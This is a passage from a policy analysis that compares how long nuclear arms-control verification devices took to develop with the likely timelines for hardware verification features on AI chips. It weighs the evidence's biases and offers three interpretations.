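Treaties also affect which devices seem to have been developed quickly. State Department officials told GAO that the readiness of NNSA's technology would influence which checks they might propose in negotiations. Diplomats therefore tend to ask for measurements that existing equipment can make, as the INF negotiators did, and the equipment then seems to arrive quickly. Treaties leave out harder measurements, and the devices for making them stay in laboratories. Equipment for an AI agreement would also seem to arrive quickly if the agreement relied on tested methods,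 but not if it depended on counting the operations in a training run.

Small and irregular budgets slowed past projects, so their timelines overstate how long the work would take with adequate funding. As a rough correction, if VNIIEF had built the AVNG as quickly as American laboratories built comparable systems, the whole project would have taken six to eight years instead of thirteen, and the Russian and American experts would still have had to finish authenticating it.

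Some verification devices presumably take longer to develop because their measurements are harder to make, or harder to make without revealing secrets. In July 2023, NNSA rated its detector for high explosives at high maturity, but still rated its device for measuring the mass of nuclear material at low maturity. Both had the same sponsor and neither had a treaty to verify, so money and missing treaties can't fully explain the gap.

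The record of chip features has its own bias, because companies announce what they finish. A security function that Nvidia dropped before tape-out would leave no public trace, whereas conference papers describe the AVNG's failures. Comparing published chip features with the whole nuclear record therefore makes chip development look more successful than it is.

### Three ways to read the evidence

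Nuclear timelines may be too pessimistic for AI chips, because governments and companies have moved faster when they badly wanted a result. The INF equipment was working at Votkinsk 28 months after the treaty. Nvidia added confidential computing late in the design of the H100, and it has far more money than the nuclear laboratories did. Agreeing on requirements and winning acceptance take up nearly half of the nine-year treaty-grade timeline, and a frightening incident could shorten both. Governments could use cruder checks in the meantime.

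These timelines look too optimistic given what the successful devices had in common. Those devices were simple or had an inspectorate as a customer, and the things they checked changed slowly. The combined American and Soviet nuclear arsenals fell from more than 60,000 weapons in the 1980s to fewer than 10,000, so inspectors had less to check over time. The stock of AI computing power, by contrast, is growing 2.5-fold a year, and each new design would need to be authenticated again.

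Chip engineers may also face a deadline that nuclear engineers did not. Ansari points out that governments can impose hardware features only while a few companies make nearly all advanced chips, and expects that period to last about as long as it takes to develop and deploy the features. Fewer than two dozen factories could make moderately advanced chips in 2023, but China is investing heavily in its own. A feature that took as long as the AVNG might not be ready until governments could no longer require it.

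A third view is that planners should choose a precedent for each stage rather than a single benchmark, because an average of 28 months and 13 years describes neither project. On this view, the INF equipment is a reasonable guide to adapting software that vendors already have. For new silicon, Nvidia's own record is a better guide than any nuclear project. The AVNG is the best guide to agreeing on a treaty-grade device, and the IAEA's cameras are the best guide to testing and maintaining one. No precedent in either field shows how long two rivals would take to accept a device as complicated as a guarantee processor.

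Adding up stages can underestimate the total because people tend to leave out delays they have not foreseen. Even the IAEA's camera replacement overran its schedule, although the agency had a finished product and was its own customer. The totals of three, seven and nine years are therefore more likely to be too short than too long, unless governments put far more effort into the work than they did for nearly all the nuclear devices.
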